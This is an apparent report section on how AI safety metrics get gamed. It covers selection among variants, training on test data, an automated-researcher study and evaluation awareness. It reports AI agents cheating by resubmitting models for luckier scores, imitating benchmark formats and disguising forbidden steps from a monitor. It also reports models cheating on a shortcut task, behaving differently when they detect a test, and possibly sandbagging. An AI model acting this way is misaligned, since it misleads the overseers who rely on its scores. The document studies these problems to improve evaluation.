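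In the causal case, the metric and the goal are correlated in the systems people have observed, but changing the metric directly doesn't change the goal. For example, a model that opens with a refusal usually won't help, but a defence that only teaches it to open that way can fool some judges, as described earlier. Obfuscated gradients similarly raised measured robust accuracy without making the models robust. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example with reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training. Longer answers may be better on average because they are more informative, but a chatbot trained to raise its reward model score may just make its answers longer.

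The adversarial case involves another party with its own goal. British officials in colonial India supposedly paid for dead cobras, and some people bred cobras to collect the money. A company that needs a good safety score could likewise train its model on published jailbreak prompts. The other party can also be the AI system itself. The 2022 paper on reward models described its own models as too weak to game the metric in this way, but said later ones might be able to.

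### The best of 20 variants

Suppose a team makes 20 equally good variants of a defence and measures each with a standard error of 2 points, with independent errors. The highest of 20 random draws from a bell curve is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. The top-scoring variant will therefore score, on average, about 1.87 × 2 = 3.7 points above its true value.

| Equally good variants tested | Average overstatement for the best one |
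|---|---|
| 5 | 2.3 points |
| 20 | 3.7 points |
| 100 | 5.0 points |
| 1,000 | 6.5 points |

Significance tests don't solve this. If none of the 20 variants improves on the baseline and the comparisons are independent, there is about a 40% chance that at least one variant's 95% interval for the gain lies entirely above zero.

Testing every variant and the baseline on the same prompts also reduces the overstatement. With 20 variants, it falls from 3.7 to about 2.6 points if the errors have a correlation of 0.5.

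Real variants usually differ in quality, so picking the best-scoring one is still worthwhile. If true quality also varies with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best-scoring of 20 variants will on average score 5.3 points above the mean, and its true quality will be 2.6 points above it. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes the regressional case as the easiest to beat, because someone who knows the size of the errors can correct for them, here by halving the measured lead over the mean.

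A fresh test set removes the overstatement without requiring that knowledge. The team picks the best-scoring variant on one set of prompts, then measures it once on another. The second score still contains error, but it is as likely to be too low as too high. This stops working if the team rejects the result and tests another variant on the second set, because it is then selecting on that set too.

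A plan fixed in advance makes that harder to do unnoticed. It should name the metric, the number of variants and the comparison the team will report. A stricter approach is to limit access to the test: someone outside the team keeps the test items, allows only a few submissions and returns only a score.

### Training on the test

Training on a metric, or on data that resemble its test, can raise the score much more than choosing among finished variants. Training reinforces any change that improves results on its examples, including changes that help only on similar examples.

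Suppose a team wants a more honest model and trains it on 2,000 requests for misleading press releases, rewarding accurate replies. The model might become more honest in general, or it might learn only that press releases need accurate figures. The team couldn't tell which had happened from a test of new press releases, even if no test item appeared in training. It would need to test the model in other situations, such as when it works as a coding agent and has to report a failed task. Outlier exposure had the same problem in anomaly detection, where its largest gain came on test anomalies that resembled its training examples.

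In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) found that optimising a model on a single safety benchmark did not produce an improvement that generalised. They therefore used several benchmarks for each problem and kept another hidden.

### Automated researchers

The study used Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, as an automated researcher that proposed training methods, tried them on small open models and used the scores to decide what to try next. Five agents worked in parallel on each of ten alignment failures, including deception, compliance with jailbreaks and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief). They had up to 48 hours, with about 30 minutes of training per method. This is a severe test for a safety metric because the agents can try far more methods than a human team could.

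On each benchmark, a method's score was the share of the possible improvement that it achieved:

closed fraction = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline).

Raising a score from 0.6 to 0.8, for example, closes half of the gap to 1. The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of the closed fractions on three to five benchmarks. If the fractions are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, the ordinary average is 0.63 but the geometric mean is 0.43. A method scores zero overall if it closes none of the gap on just one benchmark.

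The team also took precautions against particular ways of gaming the metrics:

| Way to get a misleading gain | Precaution |
|---|---|
| Train on the test items | The agents never see them, and a monitor reads the code and rejects any use of benchmark data |
| Copy a stronger model's behaviour | The monitor rejects training data from the agent itself or a larger model |
| Fit the method to the known benchmarks | A separate evaluator also runs a hidden benchmark that the agents can't access |
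| Change the explanation to suit the result | Each agent writes up its method before training, and the text is then frozen |
| Damage the model's general abilities | The evaluator disqualifies methods that clearly lower scores on knowledge, mathematics or following instructions |

On the hidden benchmarks, the method with the highest optimised score beat the untrained model for all ten failures. For deception, the agents optimised three parts of MASK, and the hidden benchmark was a different test, DeceptionBench. Some hidden benchmarks were less independent. The one for power seeking used new games from a collection the agents had already optimised on.

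The team then used the hidden benchmark to choose among the leading methods, so it was no longer a fresh test of the chosen ones. For a final check they used Petri, a tool in which one language model generates scenarios and questions for another over several turns. The chosen methods reduced the unwanted behaviour for almost every failure and conversation length. Gains on the hidden benchmarks also carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger.

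The check on general abilities was weak. Scores for following instructions fell for all ten reported methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. These methods still passed because the check used only 200 to 300 questions per test, so it misses most falls smaller than about 11 to 13 points. At least some of the methods that improved safety may therefore have made the models less useful.

Chen and colleagues also searched the agents' work for cheating and found it in 39 of 1,601 cases, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping for a luckier score. If repeated scores of one model vary with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of ten scores will be 3.1 points too high on average. Other agents imitated a benchmark's format in their training data or disguised a forbidden step to avoid detection by the monitor. None of the reported methods came from cheating,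 but 2.4% is a minimum, since some cheating may have gone unnoticed. Claude Opus 4.8 confirmed the suspected cases, and because the agents are copies of it, it may miss the same things they do.

#### The comparison with 28 researchers

Anthropic's *automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* compares the agents with a human baseline of 30 ideas from 28 people who had worked on AI safety for 2.5 years on average. Each person had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap and the people closed 20%.

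But the agents could see their scores and try again, while the researchers had to submit an idea without testing it. The agents' result is also the best of about 150 methods, compared with about four human ideas per failure. Even if the human and agent ideas had the same average quality and spread, the best of 150 would beat the best of four by about 1.6 standard deviations. On three of the seven failures, the human baseline was weak because no human idea both improved the score and passed the check on general abilities.

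Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison either. The result does show that agents costing about $4 an hour can find methods that beat experienced researchers' untested ideas when the problem already has good benchmarks. To show that the agents are better researchers, a study would have to give people the same feedback and a similar number of attempts. Giving agents a human idea to start from didn't improve their results, so repeated testing may have mattered more than the first idea.

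In another experiment, the team used Claude Sonnet 5 to train an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The best of more than 50 attempts scored 65% for alignment on Petri, compared with 72% for the released model. Because the agent optimised the Petri score directly, the 65% is weaker evidence than the Petri results for the small models, where Petri was an independent test.

Hidden benchmarks also can't reveal a mistake that all the tests share. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that automated research could look convincing and still contain serious errors that neither people nor agents notice, even if no agent is trying to deceive. The paper mainly concerns work that is hard to check, and problems with established benchmarks are among the easier ones to check.

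### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that someone is testing it. If the model then behaves differently, the score measures its behaviour in tests, not in use. People usually worry that a model will behave better when it notices a test, but it can also behave worse.

Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports on a study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen of OpenAI. They tested whether six models respected warnings, and compared the results with the models' behaviour in similar real situations, taken from anonymised logs of the company's coding tool. All six did worse on the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The models mentioned being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of the test cases, but only 4.6% to 23.5% of the real ones.

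The models' behaviour varied greatly with what they thought the test was for. They respected the warning in 61.3% of the attempts where they guessed the purpose correctly, but in 22.8% of those where they thought it tested resistance to malicious instructions hidden in data, perhaps because they took the warning itself for such an instruction. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) likewise recommends reporting what models believe a test measures as well as how often they recognise one.

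The test was still somewhat useful for comparing models. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* says that models with better scores on it also tended to do better in real use. This is limited evidence because it covers only six models and the situations were only roughly matched, but it suggests that a test can misestimate how often a model misbehaves and still rank models usefully.

#### How much of a gain comes from awareness

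A safety gain is misleading if the new system reacts more strongly to being tested than the old one. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) gives an example with two Anthropic models. The task tempted a model to cheat by taking a shortcut, and one version of the prompt added a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour.

| | Fable 5.1 cheated | Fable 5.2 cheated | Apparent improvement |
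|---|---|---|---|
| Without the line | 57% | 34% | 23 points |
| With the line | 53% | 7% | 46 points |

Removing the line halves the measured improvement. The remaining improvement may also be inflated, because the task looked artificial even without the line. This result is tentative, since it comes from a couple of days' work on one task. The design is still useful, because testing the old and new systems with and without a cue lets a team estimate how much of its gain depends on the cue.

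Developers' reports in late 2026 describe models becoming more aware of being tested. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) discusses the system card (the report published with a model) for Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic examined the model's internal signals during behavioural tests. In 43% of the transcripts, it found signs that the model treated the situation as a test and that this influenced a concrete choice. For three earlier models, the figure was between 32% and 36%. cheema objects that the card doesn't estimate whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that estimate, readers can't tell how to adjust the safety scores.

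OpenAI found more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, according to system card passages quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. But a single figure for awareness may not mean much, because when *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) tested 37 open models in several ways, only one of 15 correlations between the measures was significant.

A model's awareness of being tested can also distort tests where a low score is the safe result. According to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic's 2026 risk report warns that a model might "sandbag", or do badly on purpose, in a test of dangerous capabilities. Sandbagging is one way an unlearning method could hide knowledge instead of removing it.

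More realistic tests should reduce the problem. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment*, a paper from OpenAI, describes tests in which a new model continues real conversations. Models showed signs of thinking they were being tested about as often in these tests as in real use. For eight of the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose frequency changed substantially between models, the tests also predicted the new model's rate after release more accurately than the previous model's rate did. This is encouraging but not conclusive, since a method no better than using the old rate would do at least this well about 11% of the time. OpenAI adds that for agents, another model has to simulate the tools' responses, and inconsistencies in these can reveal that the situation isn't real.

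### Whether every metric fails

Manheim and Garrabrant consider the regressional effect unavoidable, because any inexact metric diverges from the goal at the extremes. A gain on an optimised metric can still be meaningful, because the winner can be better than the alternatives even if it is worse than its score suggests, as in the example with 20 variants.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that the result of optimising a metric depends on how often the metric has very large errors. If the errors follow a bell curve, systems with higher scores are still better on average, but the gain in quality is smaller than the gain in score. If very large errors are much more common than very large differences in true quality, the highest scores come mostly from error, and among the top systems a higher score can even go with lower quality.

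Ordinary sampling noise is close to the first case. A flaw that a method can exploit, such as a judge that a response can fool by opening with a refusal, is closer to the second. The sceptic's argument is therefore much stronger for metrics with exploitable flaws, and an intensive search is likely to find those flaws.

Using several metrics helps if their errors differ. In the example with 20 equally good variants, averaging four metrics with independent errors cuts the overstatement from 3.7 to 1.9 points. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the overstatement only falls to about 3.0 points. Metrics that share a judge or a question format probably share errors, so adding more of them helps less than adding metrics with independent errors.

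Changing the tests also helps, because a method fitted to the old tests may fail on new ones. OpenAI uses agents that look for misbehaviour and adapt their attempts to the model's responses. It then turns some of the failures they find into fixed tests. A team that changes its tests has to rerun the baseline on each new test to calculate the gain.

Chen and colleagues provide some evidence that these measures work. Across their methods, results on Petri improved as scores on the optimised benchmarks rose, so the benchmarks still tracked the behaviour they stood for. But each method trained small models for only about half an hour, and the study did not test whether the gains survive long training on other tasks. The sceptic may still be right about much heavier optimisation. To let readers judge how much optimisation took place, a paper should state how many variants the team tried, what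 data it trained on and how often it looked at the hidden test before choosing a method.
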